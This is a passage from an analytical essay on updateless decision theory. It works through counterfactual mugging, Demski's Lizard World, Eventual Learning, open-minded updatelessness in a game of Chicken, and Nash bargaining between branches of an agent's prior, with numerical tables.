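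An honest person can exploit some agents without threatening them. In Evidential Blackmail, another case from the same paper, the agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal will happen. She then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains this rule.

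An EDT agent pays on receiving the message because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. But paying has no effect on the scandal, and 99.6% of the time the researcher asks only because the agent would pay. Under the prior, a policy of paying costs $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for a policy of refusing, so a UDT agent refuses.

If a blackmailer comes back every week, a CDT agent with enough money pays every week, since each time the threatened loss looks larger than the payment. A policy of refusing would have kept a selective blackmailer from coming at all, but it doesn't keep the honest mugger away.

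## Broad priors and the failure to learn

The priors used so far have contained only a coin, a predictor and sometimes a fraud or a blackmailer. An agent acting in the real world would need a much broader prior, because conditioning can never revive a possibility that the prior ruled out. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that this breadth is dangerous for an updateless agent. Even someone who is comfortable paying for the hundredth week has to answer this objection.

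People who say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging usually assume a prior that contains only the story's fair coin and honest predictor. A realistic agent has to learn from evidence that it faces such an offer, and that evidence is enough for an updateful agent to decide whether to pay. A UDT agent also needs a prior in which no other possibility affects whether it should pay, not even one that its evidence ruled out long ago. Demski doubts that a broad prior would meet this requirement.

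### Lizard World

In Demski's example, the agent's prior gives probability ½ each to ending up on Earth and in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful choice for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory. They have to make an exception for their own offer, because an agent that refuses to pay on Earth to earn a reward in Lizard World is already choosing updatelessly. The agent finds itself on Earth, which has no such lizards, and meets Nesov's predictor.

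Demski gives no figures, but Nesov's can be used. Let R be the value of the lizards' reward.

| Policy for the mugging on Earth | Value if the agent is on Earth | Value if it is in Lizard World | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $4,950 | $0 | $2,475 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | R | R/2 |

The agent refuses to pay once R exceeds $4,950. It knows that it is on Earth and that no lizard will reward it, but under UDT that knowledge doesn't change the weights. Because it would refuse to pay, the agent also gets nothing from the predictor if the coin lands heads. It gives up the gain that was supposed to justify updateless choice, in exchange for a reward in a world it knows isn't real.

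The less probable Lizard World is, the larger its reward R must be to make the agent refuse. If Lizard World has prior probability p, the agent refuses when R is above $4,950 × (1 − p)/p. At 1% the threshold is $490,050, and at one in a million it is about $4.95 billion. Repetition also raises the threshold if the lizards give a single reward for a wholly updateful policy. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, paying in the endless same-coin mugging is worth $495,000 as judged by the prior. So with even odds on Lizard World and R at $100,000, the agent would refuse a single demand but pay an endless series of them.

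The lizards' preference for updateful choice is only one possibility. Another world in the prior might reward agents that give away a tenth of their income on Earth, or that never learn to swim. Demski worries that a UDT agent with a broad prior would spend its life obeying arbitrary instructions like these.

One standard broad prior, the Solomonoff distribution, covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Roughly, each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves that hypothesis's weight. If describing Lizard World takes 40 more bits than describing Earth, it gets less than a trillionth of Earth's weight, and the reward would have to exceed about $5.4 quadrillion to stop the agent from paying. A very short program can specify a number far larger than that, so the high threshold does not make the agent safe. A ceiling on how much any outcome can be worth would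 help, because no reward could then make up for a small enough probability.

### Why evidence doesn't remove the lizards

One reader of Demski's essay asked whether this problem was specific to UDT. If an ordinary Bayesian agent started out confident that a God who never intervenes in the world would reward it after death for not eating apples, it would never eat one. The reader suggested addressing both cases with a reasonable prior that gives such beings little weight.

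Demski agreed that updateful agents can have this problem, but argued that UDT agents have both this problem and the Lizard World problem, which is harder to fix. An updateful agent can lower the probability of a fantasy when its observations count against it. A prior that favours simple hypotheses will tend either to penalise heavens and hells for their complexity or to make their probability depend on the evidence. Designers can also correct the agent directly by telling it that it has overestimated the value of going without apples. Observations and corrections don't change the weight that a UDT agent's prior gives to Lizard World.

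Simplicity offers only limited protection, because a hypothesis about lizards that reward behaviour in a great many worlds doesn't have to single out Earth and so can be quite short. Demski notes that if there is a limit on how much any outcome can be worth, rewards spread over many worlds leave only a little for behaviour on Earth. Lizards that reward only agents who refuse every mugging in every world would get around this.

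The apple example is awkward for Demski's answer. An agent would see exactly the same things in a world with a God who never intervenes as in a world without a God, so nothing it sees before it dies can change their relative odds. Here an updateful agent, too, depends on simplicity and correction. The lizard case is different because one look around is enough to refute Lizard World, yet the updateless agent still acts for that world's sake.

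Another reader argued that the imagined worlds might cancel out, since for every world that rewards refusing there could be an equally probable one that punishes it. UDT would then go wrong only if there were more of one sort. Demski admitted overstating the problem but thought full cancellation improbable. A small imbalance is enough when the imagined rewards are large. Suppose the prior gives a 1.01% probability to lizards who reward refusing with $100 million, and 1% to rivals who reward paying with the same amount. The difference favours refusing by $10,000, while the mugging on Earth favours paying by only about $4,850. Demski's more cautious claim was that, unless someone designs the prior to prevent it, imagined worlds will probably affect a UDT agent's actions more than its knowledge of its own world does in many situations.

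A third reader argued that an agent with limited computing time should use it on worlds that are more probable and easier to analyse than Lizard World. Lizards with similar limits probably won't be analysing Earth. If they have vastly more computing power, the agent can't work out what they want, so the lizards gain little by trying to influence it. This gives a real agent a decent practical reason to ignore most imaginary beings. It works less well against Demski's lizards, because what they want is simple enough to state in one sentence.

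One could also try to find out which imaginary beings are worth worrying about. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes a field called metacosmology, which would study the simple physical laws that could produce intelligent life, what that life would value and what resources it would have. Kosoy is concerned with beings that might be simulating an artificial agent to influence it. She suggests that such research might, in principle, help designers build an "atheist prior" that leaves these beings out, although she thinks this might be very difficult in practice. An atheist prior would deal with the lizards only if its designers had thought of everything that resembles them. Kosoy also warns that the knowledge could be hazardous, and that people would need to commit beforehand to rejecting blackmail from potential simulators.

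### Puppies, rainbows and nosy neighbours

Lizard World may look too contrived to show that UDT has a general problem with learning. A more systematic argument came out of an exchange between Demski and Cousin_it, co-inventor of the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Demski had imagined designers who can't tell which of two priors represents human beliefs and want an AI system to find out, and thought the system should be updateful about which is right.

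Cousin_it didn't see why. Suppose one envelope contains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation would show which is which. UDT handles this without any change. An agent that has time for the calculation does it and opens the one with $100. An agent without time leaves both alone, since opening one at random loses $4,950 on average.

Demski replied with an example of an agent that doesn't know what it ought to value. There are two equally probable universes, one where puppies are valuable and one where rainbows are, and the agent can observe which one it is in. Rainbows are easier to make, so filling the rainbow universe with rainbows is worth 100, while filling the puppy universe with puppies is worth 90. If each universe's values concern only that universe, the best of the agent's four policies is to make whatever is valuable in the universe it observes, as Cousin_it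 would expect.

Demski then changes one assumption, so that the values that hold in the puppy universe give equal weight to puppies in both universes, and the values that hold in the rainbow universe do the same for rainbows. Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbours.

| Policy | Value with ordinary hypotheses | Value with nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
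| Make puppies in the rainbow universe and rainbows in the puppy universe | 0 | 95 |
| Make puppies in the puppy universe and rainbows in the rainbow universe | 95 | 95 |

With nosy neighbours, always making rainbows has an expected value of 100, because there is a ½ chance that rainbows are the right thing to make, and if they are, the agent gets 100 for each universe. A UDT agent therefore ignores good evidence about its values and makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters.

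The result depends on how nosy the neighbours are. If each set of values gives things in the other universe a weight of n, where 1 means full weight, always making rainbows is worth 50 × (1 + n), and making the right thing in each universe is worth 95. The agent ignores its evidence only if n is above 0.9. If filling a universe with puppies were worth 10 instead of 90, the threshold would fall to 0.1. If puppies and rainbows were equally easy to make, the two policies would only tie, even with n at 1. So the problem is worst where one possible set of values is much easier to satisfy than the other.

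Cousin_it wondered whether nosy hypotheses make sense. In the envelope problem, a nosy hypothesis would be something like "the left envelope contains $100 even in the world where the right one does". Demski answered that such hypotheses are at least mathematically acceptable. For example, someone might value certain facts of arithmetic, and the facts of arithmetic include what every possible computation does. Some computations in the rainbow universe would accurately model the puppy universe, so if the agent's values in the rainbow universe counted rainbows inside computations, what it does in the puppy universe would matter to those values.

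Demski also said that the argument doesn't depend on nosy hypotheses making sense. A broad prior contains a great deal of nonsense, which is hard to remove without learning. Someone who thought that nosy hypotheses always made sense might be content with UDT, because they would see making rainbows in the puppy universe as just paying another counterfactual mugger. The disagreement seems to be about whether the two cases are alike. The calculation in favor of making rainbows has the same form as the one in favor of paying on tails, so anyone who accepts one and rejects the other has to say which possible worlds deserve a sacrifice.

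Demski's imagined critic refuses to draw such a line. He says that UDT departs from what would be best in the agent's own branch only when there is a good reason, and that forcing the agent to learn means forcing it to ignore that reason. Demski replies that a reason that comes from the prior is good only if the prior is good. Whoever sets up a decision problem assumes a good prior by writing the right probabilities into the problem, but nobody does that for a real agent.

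### Learning-UDT and Eventual Learning

Demski states two conditions that an agent might meet if it is to learn. P₀ is the agent's original prior, and Pₙ is P₀ conditioned on everything the agent observes in its first n weeks.

An agent satisfies Learning-UDT if, for every n, there is a time tₙ after which all its decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. Demski explained to a reader that an agent can't comply by passing through each prior briefly, because every decision after tₙ has to agree with Pₙ. As the condition includes n = 0, the agent's decisions must eventually maximise expected utility according to its original prior too. Learning-UDT therefore mostly restricts the prior, since the decisions that are best under it must eventually be the same as those that are best under all of its updated versions.

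Fresh-coin mugging meets this restriction. After the first n weeks, the agent should pay under both P₀ and Pₙ, since neither includes the result of any later toss. No agent can satisfy Learning-UDT in same-coin mugging, because P₀ requires it to pay every week from some point on, while P₁, which includes the report of tails, requires it to refuse every week from some point on. Nor can any agent satisfy it in Lizard World if the lizards offer a large enough reward for each refusal on Earth. Demski remarks in a footnote that Learning-UDT doesn't specify how fast an agent must learn and that even a completely updateful agent satisfies it, but under the definition as stated, such an agent satisfies it only where P₀ and its updated versions agree. An updateful agent refuses every fresh-coin demand, although it should pay under P₀.

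Eventual Learning allows the agent to abandon its original prior. In week t, the agent follows UDT using the prior P_f(t), where f is a function that never decreases and grows without limit. If f(t) equals t, the agent conditions on each week's observations as soon as the week is over. If f(t) were always 0, the agent would be an ordinary UDT agent, but Eventual Learning excludes this case because f must grow. Demski has in mind something between the two, with f growing slowly enough for the agent to solve problems like counterfactual mugging, while ensuring that it eventually takes any given fact into account.

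Demski uses Eventual Learning to show what UDT lacks, but doesn't claim that rational agents must obey it. An agent that satisfies it will eventually stop paying in same-coin mugging and stop obeying the lizards.

### Absorbing each observation ten weeks late

A simple example is an agent that ignores each observation for ten weeks and then conditions on it. It uses P₀ in weeks 0 to 9, P₁ in week 10, P₂ in week 11, and so on, so f(t) is 0 through week 9 and t − 9 afterwards.

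In same-coin mugging, the agent hears in week 0 that the coin landed tails. It pays in weeks 0 to 9 because P₀ still gives heads a probability of ½. In week 10 it absorbs the report, becomes certain of tails, and permanently stops paying, having made ten payments. In fresh-coin mugging, each demand depends on a new toss whose result the agent won't absorb for another ten weeks, so it always gives the current week's coin even odds and pays forever.

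This is close to what many people feel they would do. The agent eventually stops paying on a single lost coin but keeps paying on new ones. Lizard World also affects its choices only for a while. Suppose P₀ gives even odds to Earth and Lizard World, and the lizards offer $6,000 for each fresh-coin demand the agent would refuse on Earth. By P₀, refusing is then worth $3,000 and paying $2,475, so the agent refuses for ten weeks. In week 10 it updates on the fact that it is on Earth, and from then on it pays. If the lizards made the same offer for same-coin demands, and the agent learned in the same week that it was on Earth and that the coin had landed tails, it would never pay, at first because of the lizards and later because of the coin.

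The agent does badly when a demand comes late. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin and reports the result at once, but waits eleven weeks before it asks for $100 or pays the $10,000. By then the agent has updated on the result, so it refuses. If the predictor does this every week with a new coin, the agent refuses every time. This is worse than ceasing to pay in same-coin mugging, because about half of these coins land heads, and an agent that paid would actually receive the rewards. The ten-week agent forgoes an average of $4,950 a week because of a delay that doesn't change the stakes.

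The table shows what the agent's delay costs by its original prior, with a weekly discount factor of 0.99.

| Problem | What the ten-week agent does | Value by P₀ | Value of always paying, by P₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same coin, a demand every week | Pays ten times, then refuses | $47,331 | $495,000 |
| Fresh coin every week, immediate demand | Always pays | $495,000 | $495,000 |
| Fresh coin every week, demand eleven weeks later | Always refuses | $0 | $443,192 |

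At the start of same-coin mugging, the agent can foresee that it will stop paying in week 10. It would spend up to about $447,700 on a device that made it keep paying, so it is not reflectively stable.

A slower schedule partly fixes this. Suppose that in week t the agent has absorbed only the observations from the first half of its life, so that f(t) is t/2, rounded down. If each demand comes eleven weeks after its coin, the agent refuses the first ten demands and pays all the later ones, because it waits longer and longer before absorbing each new observation. It also keeps paying for longer on a single coin. If a same-coin mugging starts in week 100, the agent makes 102 payments before it stops.

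But the predictor can lengthen its delays too. If it reports a coin in week s and demands payment in week 3s, the agent with the slower schedule refuses every demand after the first two. Every schedule that satisfies Eventual Learning has this weakness, because the agent eventually updates on each report and the predictor can wait until then to demand payment. An agent that never updated on some of the reports would avoid the problem, but it might then never update on the fact that it isn't in Lizard World.

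### Bounded links between branches

One could also restrict the prior itself instead of changing how the agent uses it. In same-coin mugging, the agent's choices on tails affect its income on heads every week, forever. Demski suggests assuming that such links between branches are bounded. An agent could then follow ordinary UDT and still learn, because after a time its choices in one branch would no longer affect the others.

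Demski compares this with the assumption, often made in research on how agents learn by exploring, that the world contains no deadly traps. Nobody believes this is true, but if any untried action might be fatal, an agent may never have good reason to try anything new, so theorists often need the assumption to get any results about learning at all. Bounded links might play a similar role in a theory of learning for UDT.

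The imaginary critic objects that if reality doesn't limit such links, an agent that assumes it does is deluded. Demski concedes, at least for the moment, that reality forbids neither same-coin mugging nor Lizard World, but also argues that the link between the branches exists only from the agent's point of view. The link is the agent's belief that the predictor's simulation matches what the agent would really have done. An agent with limited computing power can hold only finitely many such beliefs at a time, so limited intelligence might be enough to bound the links. This argument seems too quick, because the single belief "The predictor will simulate me correctly every week" links the branches forever. Demski's agent acquires that belief in the third week from one short answer.

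Researchers do not yet know when ordinary UDT is compatible with Eventual Learning. The prior would have to be rich enough for the agent to learn what kind of decision problem it faces, including counterfactual muggings, but exclude worlds like the lizards'. Demski is not sure that such a prior exists. The essay credits Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, with at least some progress on the question.

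### Whether any rule can pick out the safe updates

A commenter on the essay, apparently Martín Soto, thought it was a mistake to look for a general solution. An agent that updates can fall into traps, where learning something leaves it worse off, while an agent that never updates is stuck with its prior. The commenter holds that no general rule can identify in advance which updates are safe. Even an agent that updates only on which beliefs it endorses might meet someone who punishes agents for doing so. For example, absorbing an old observation frees the ten-week agent from the lizards but makes it lose the delayed rewards, and its schedule doesn't distinguish the two cases.

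Demski was willing to assume such punishments away to get clean results, provided that the resulting theory still behaved fairly sensibly when they occurred. In the same exchange, Demski proposed paying only some of the demands, and answered the objection that each demand still forces a choice by saying that an agent can consistently choose differently on different occasions. That is right, and the ten-week agent keeps about a tenth of what always paying is worth by its original prior, while limiting its loss on tails to $956 in present value instead of $10,000. But the compromise provides no reason to stop after ten weeks rather than twenty.

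Soto would prefer to study the priors people actually have and the environment they live in, to find out which kinds of learning tend to be safe there. Demski defended more abstract work, arguing that the main results of a simplified theory often survive when its assumptions become more realistic, as most of Newton's predictions survived general relativity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to Soto in another discussion, rejected the idea that updateless agents refuse to learn. He wrote that such an agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would have wanted it to in that branch. It never needs to stay ignorant, except perhaps where some perverse agent harms itself to punish it for knowing something. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can take in any information it likes, but said it must decide beforehand how much its actions should depend on that information, because more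 dependence helps it in some situations and lets other agents exploit it in others. Agents with different priors will make this choice differently, and may then fail to cooperate with one another.

Yudkowsky's description fits most of the cases here. The agent in Lizard World knows that it is on Earth, and the agent with ordinary hypotheses about puppies and rainbows makes full use of what it sees. But his defence assumes that the past self's wishes are worth carrying out. Demski's objection concerns a past self that knew almost nothing and gave weight to lizards. The lizards would be wasting their money, but they are still in that self's prior.

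In a comment on Demski's essay dated 12 December 2025, the commenter takes a position between these views. The commenter is probably Kosoy, since the comment links to Kosoy's page and presents the proposal there as the writer's own research. The commenter agrees with Demski that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning eventually means moving to something like updated beliefs, and an agent that does so cannot keep up its links with an unreal world forever. The commenter proposes that agents rely on their prior about physics but learn about logic.

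According to the comment, this proposal has a precise form in a theory called Formal Computational Realism. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* presents an earlier theory that seems closely related. Agents in the earlier theory have hypotheses about both the physical state of the world and the results of computations, which gives a natural place to draw the line. The comment requires the agent to have no regret, which in learning theory usually means that, in the long run, it does about as well on average as if it had known from the start what it eventually learns. The author believes this requirement implies something like Eventual Learning but has not yet proved it.

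If it does, the implication presumably concerns logic more than physics. An agent that always relies on its prior about physics would still pay forever on Demski's coin, but would stop paying on a digit of π once it learned the digit. It would also keep obeying the lizards if they differ from us only in their physical circumstances, so the proposal doesn't seem to change the result in Demski's main example.

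## Revising the commitment when new possibilities come to mind

Lizard World causes trouble because the agent's prior includes too many possibilities, but leaving some out can also cause trouble. An agent that pays Nesov's predictor once may never have considered that the predictor could return a week later and demand payment again for the same toss. The earlier calculations for repeated demands assumed that the agent chose a policy covering every visit from the start, which it can't do if it hasn't imagined some of those visits.

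### Uncertainty and unawareness

An agent is unaware of a possibility if it has never thought of it, and uncertain about it if it has thought of it and given it some probability. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of something that would have changed its plan, as when a player discovers a crucial rule halfway through a board game. They worry that an early AI system might rush to commit before it had thought of everything relevant, because agents that commit first often have an advantage.

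Ordinary conditioning doesn't cover such discoveries, because it can't raise a probability of zero. If an agent is certain that X or Y is true and then thinks of Z, it needs a new prior that covers all three, and philosophers disagree about how to set it. Under reverse Bayesianism, a popular partial answer, the agent keeps the ratios between the probabilities of its old possibilities. Macé and colleagues report that critics, including Anna Mahtani, object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. *Awareness revision and belief extension* tries to preserve the principle by having the agent settle which of its old propositions correspond to which new ones before it assigns probabilities. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, De Canson (2024) argues that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate new possibilities without amendment.

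This dispute hardly affects the coin in the mugging. Realizing that the predictor might return doesn't seem to affect how a fair coin lands, so heads and tails should stay equally likely.

Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways of being updateless when awareness can grow. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. This is dynamically consistent, but it is a poor way to choose if the old prior left out something important. The agent can also be left without instructions, for instance if a newly discovered rule forbids its planned move. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

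An open-minded agent can therefore change its plan without becoming updateful, because it adds possibilities to its prior but doesn't rule out branches based on what it has seen. One commenter compared this to the philosopher Chris Meacham's proposal that an agent estimate its initial probabilities and follow the plan that was best according to those probabilities.

### A driver who never thought of the crazy type

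Macé and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor, who drive straight at each other. Each can swerve or dare (drive on). The predictor moves first, but it has already foreseen Alice's whole policy. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash.

A normal predictor chooses the best response to Alice's policy. It dares if she would swerve on seeing it dare, and swerves if she would dare anyway. Once it has dared, she is better off swerving, but a policy of always daring ensures that a normal predictor never dares. She gains from this policy for much the same reason that a UDT agent gains from refusing a selective blackmailer.

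A crazy predictor dares whatever Alice's policy is. This type needn't be irrational, since it might simply enjoy crashing, and it includes predictors that dare by mistake. Let p be Alice's prior probability that she faces a crazy predictor. If she always dares, she gets 0 against the normal type and −10 against the crazy type, so this policy is worth

(1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p.

If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both types dare, and she gets −1 in either case. Swerving is the better policy when p is above 1/10, because −1 is then greater than −10p. An updateful Alice would swerve at any value of p, because once the predictor has dared she compares only −1 with −10.

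Suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve, but it dares. Macé and colleagues assume that she then thinks of the crazy type, although they note that she might instead wonder whether her senses had deceived her. A closed-minded Alice carries on as if there were no crazy predictors, and crashes if she has met one. An open-minded Alice asks what value p should have had from the beginning.

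| Value of p in the revised prior | Always daring | Swerving if the predictor dares | What open-minded Alice does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | Dares |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | Either |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | Swerves |

Alice would arrive at 50% if she gave the two types equal probability because she had no reason to favour either. Macé and colleagues call that unrealistic and suggest that she might instead consider what sort of evolutionary process could have produced her opponent.

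A normal predictor can take advantage of this, because it foresees what Alice will do once the crazy type has occurred to her. Daring gives her the idea of a crazy predictor, and if her revised p will be above 1/10, she will then swerve, so the predictor's best move is to dare. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 because the predictor would have given way to her.

### Optimal or unexploitable

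*Open-minded updatelessness* calls an agent "awareness growth-exploitable" if, for some priors and some type of adversary, two conditions hold. First, the adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new. Second, the policies that are now best among those still available give the agent strictly less expected utility against that adversary than the policies that were best before its awareness grew, when both are evaluated from its new state of awareness. Alice meets both conditions when p is above 1/10, because against a normal predictor her new policy is worth −1 and her old one 0.

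Macé and colleagues define two versions of open-minded updatelessness. In the ex-ante optimal version, an agent always adopts the best available policy according to its revised prior. In the unexploitable version, the agent does the same unless the change would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before its awareness grew.

No agent can always be both optimal by its revised prior and unexploitable. These requirements conflict when an adversary benefits from making the agent aware of something, and the resulting policy change hurts the agent in worlds with that adversary but helps it on average over all the worlds in its revised prior. In the Chicken example with p at 50%, the unexploitable Alice dares, for an expected payoff of −5, while the optimal Alice swerves, for −1. Daring gives her 1 more than swerving against a normal predictor but 9 less against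 a crazy one, and she thinks the two equally likely.

Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal version because they think the other version gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice endorses her revised prior and wants the policy that is best under it, she has to accept that a normal predictor will sometimes beat her. This seems right in the example, where she would otherwise give up a lot to deny her opponent a small gain.

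### What commenters objected

A commenter, Dagon, objected that in a contest of commitments, any means of revoking a commitment gives up value. If Alice is nearly certain that she has committed first against a rational opponent, she should dare, and being able to back out can only weaken her position. Dagon thought the example works only because it introduces an irrational opponent, and that Alice could have allowed for this from the start by giving some probability to her model being wrong. The reply, in the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, was that such a catch-all hypothesis is sensible and could prevent some bad commitments. But Alice still has to decide what to do once a specific possibility has occurred to her, and she can judge her policy either by her old prior or by the one she should have had.

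The commenter who first described such contests, calling them commitment races, argued that open-mindedness does not solve the problem. Agents could commit to crazy strategies in order to make others aware of them. An open-minded agent that discovers a threat would revise its prior and give in, even though it never updates. Defenders of open-mindedness answered that if Alice had been fully aware from the start, she would have swerved anyway, and a normal predictor would have exploited that too. Becoming aware late, they argued, therefore leaves her no worse off than having been aware all along. They added that an open-minded agent rewards others only for telling it things it would have wanted to know.

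That answer works if the share of crazy predictors is fixed. But suppose some normal predictors can make themselves crazy, and do so only against drivers who would swerve. A policy of always daring would deter them, so Alice should count only the predictors that would be crazy against any driver. If these make up less than a tenth of the total, she should dare, even if many others have already made themselves crazy.

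Another commenter worried that the proposal depends on questions that should be answered first, especially how an agent should set its prior. Macé and colleagues leave that question open and treat the answer as an input to their theory. The problem is most serious for mathematics. An agent might first think of a digit of π just as it learns a proof of the digit's value, and nobody knows how to determine what probability it should have assigned to that value beforehand. The proposal's defenders consider this a problem for every theory that relies on priors over mathematical facts.

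### When an open-minded agent might close its mind

An agent that is open-minded today could still decide to fix its policy for good. Macé and colleagues think it would want to do so only if at least one of three conditions holds. Staying open-minded might take more computation. The agent might expect open-mindedness to lead it to beliefs or values it doesn't now endorse. Or others might treat it differently if its policy were fixed, for example because they can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment.

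The worry about beliefs the agent doesn't endorse applies to the lizards. Describing Lizard World to an open-minded agent makes it aware of a new possibility. If the agent then decides that its prior should have given the lizards enough weight to justify refusing, it will start refusing to pay.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* uses the term more broadly, to cover revisions that could also remove lizards from the prior. Demski argues that people are still working out which prior is correct and should revise theirs as they make progress. A commenter who had worked on the original proposal replied that it also let an agent revise its prior by reflecting on how to set one. As Demski acknowledges, the broader version needs a standard for priors other than accuracy, because a perfectly accurate prior would already give probability 1 to the way the coin landed.

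### A predictor that comes back

None of these sources applies the theory in detail to a predictor that keeps returning. The application and calculations here are original and leave out discounting.

Suppose an agent has thought only of a single demand. It pays $100 on tails because paying is worth $4,950 by its prior. A week later the predictor demands another $100 for the same toss and explains that each payment has a matching $10,000 reward on heads. The agent had never thought of this possibility, so it revises its prior. The revised prior still gives the coin even odds, and each further payment is worth another $4,950, so an open-minded agent never stops paying, unlike one that satisfies Eventual Learning. Wanting to stop in week 100 doesn't count as a new discovery, because the agent had thought of tails before its first payment.

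It is less clear what a closed-minded agent would do. If its plan was to pay whenever the predictor asks after tails, it pays again. If its plan was to hand over one particular $100, the plan doesn't cover the second visit. The agent had no reason to distinguish these plans because it had considered only a single demand.

Suppose instead that on the second visit the predictor reveals that there was only one $10,000 reward, which required 150 payments. Under the revised prior, a policy of making them all is worth $5,000 − $7,500 = −$2,500, so the agent should not have started paying. It can't take back its first payment, so it compares only the policies that include it. Stopping now is worth −$50, which is better than −$2,500, so the agent refuses to pay again.

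The answer changes if the predictor reveals these terms later. An agent that has already made 60 payments gets −$3,000 by stopping and −$2,500 by finishing, so it makes the other 90 payments, even though it judges that it should have refused the first. This isn't the sunk cost fallacy, because by the prior the remaining payments cost $4,500 and still secure a reward worth $5,000. The agent finishes whenever it learns the terms after more than 50 payments, so a predictor that wants all 150 has a reason to withhold the terms until then.

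### Demands revealed one at a time

A predictor could go further and never reveal the full terms. Each week it explains that the single reward also depended on this week's payment, and the agent never imagines that there will be another demand. Before the nth payment, the agent compares a total of $5,000 − $50 × n for paying with −$50 × (n − 1) for refusing. Paying is always better by $4,950, so the agent never stops. From the 101st payment on, it would have done better never to start. If it had known the length of the series in advance, it would have refused any series longer than 100 payments.

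This pattern doesn't fit the definition of awareness growth-exploitability. At every visit, the agent's revised policy is better than the old one, judged from its new state of awareness. The loss appears only when one compares the whole series with refusing at the outset, a policy that never looked best to the agent. An agent that follows the unexploitable version of open-mindedness therefore also keeps paying.

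A sensible agent would notice the pattern after a few surprises. It would then become aware of the general possibility of further demands and would be merely uncertain how many there will be. Suppose its revised prior includes a fixed chance of another demand after each one, the same on heads and tails, and treats every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of at least n demands is then 1/n, and the probability of exactly n is 1/(n(n + 1)). A policy of making the nth payment, after all the earlier ones, adds

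$5,000 × 1/(n(n + 1)) − $50 × 1/n

to the agent's total. This is positive up to the 98th payment, zero for the 99th and negative afterwards. The agent can therefore pay 98 times and then refuse, a policy worth about $4,691 by its revised prior. Unlike the earlier agent that knew the chance of another demand, it eventually stops, because each visit makes a persistent predictor more likely.

The table shows how three agents do if the reward actually requires 150 or 300 payments. The values assume even odds on the coin and use the true length of the series.

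| Agent | Payments on tails | Value if the reward requires 150 | Value if the reward requires 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the length from the start | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Takes each new demand for the last | All | −$2,500 | −$10,000 |
| Allows for any chance of another demand | 98 | −$4,900 | −$4,900 |

Revealing demands one at a time therefore lets a predictor extract more when a single reward covers all the payments. Awareness reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it. In a series of 150 demands, the more aware agent does worse than the naive one, because it pays $9,800 on tails and then forfeits the reward on heads by stopping. Its caution helps only in longer series.

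The predictor gains nothing from secrecy if each payment has its own reward, because a fully informed agent would pay every time anyway. An honest predictor can conceal the terms only by omitting some of them. If it told the agent at the first visit that one payment was enough for the reward, and then demanded another for the same reward, it would have lied. The agent could protect itself completely by asking at the first visit how many payments the reward required, but an agent that has never thought of a second demand has no reason to ask.

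## Bargaining between the paying and the receiving outcome

Bargaining might justify Demski's compromise of paying some of the demands on a single coin and refusing the rest. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* takes up a suggestion from Garrabrant and Appel that an agent could treat the branches of its prior as parties to a negotiation, instead of adding up their gains and losses.

### The Nash bargaining solution

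In 1950 John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the benefits of an agreement. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, among those that leave nobody worse off than that point.

Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. An even split gives the largest product, 50 × 50 = 2,500. If one of them could get $20 elsewhere, the solution gives her $60 and the other person $40, because each then gains $40 from agreeing.

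The Nash rule needs no exchange rate between the parties' gains, because counting one party's gains in cents instead of dollars multiplies every product by 100 and doesn't change the ranking. In *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, Rachmilevitch (2014) proves versions of the claim that the rule is a compromise between the largest total and equal shares, leaning towards the largest total.

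The parties can differ in their beliefs instead of their interests. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, in *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, apply the rule to experts who have different priors and must choose a treatment together. These experts bargain after seeing a shared set of data, whereas the branches of an updateless agent's prior have to bargain before the coin lands, because only one branch is left afterwards. The agent works out what the branches would agree to and does it, without any actual negotiation.

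### Five visits and $500

In Demski's example, the agent has $500 and the predictor comes five times, citing the same toss each time. The agent chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails. For k payments the product is

(500 + 10,000k)(500 − 100k).

| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product | Average wealth by the prior |
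|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | $25,250 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. An agent that maximised its average wealth would pay all five times. The first payment multiplies wealth on heads by 21 and cuts wealth on tails by a fifth. The third raises wealth on heads by only about half and cuts wealth on tails by a third, so the product of the two wealth levels falls slightly.

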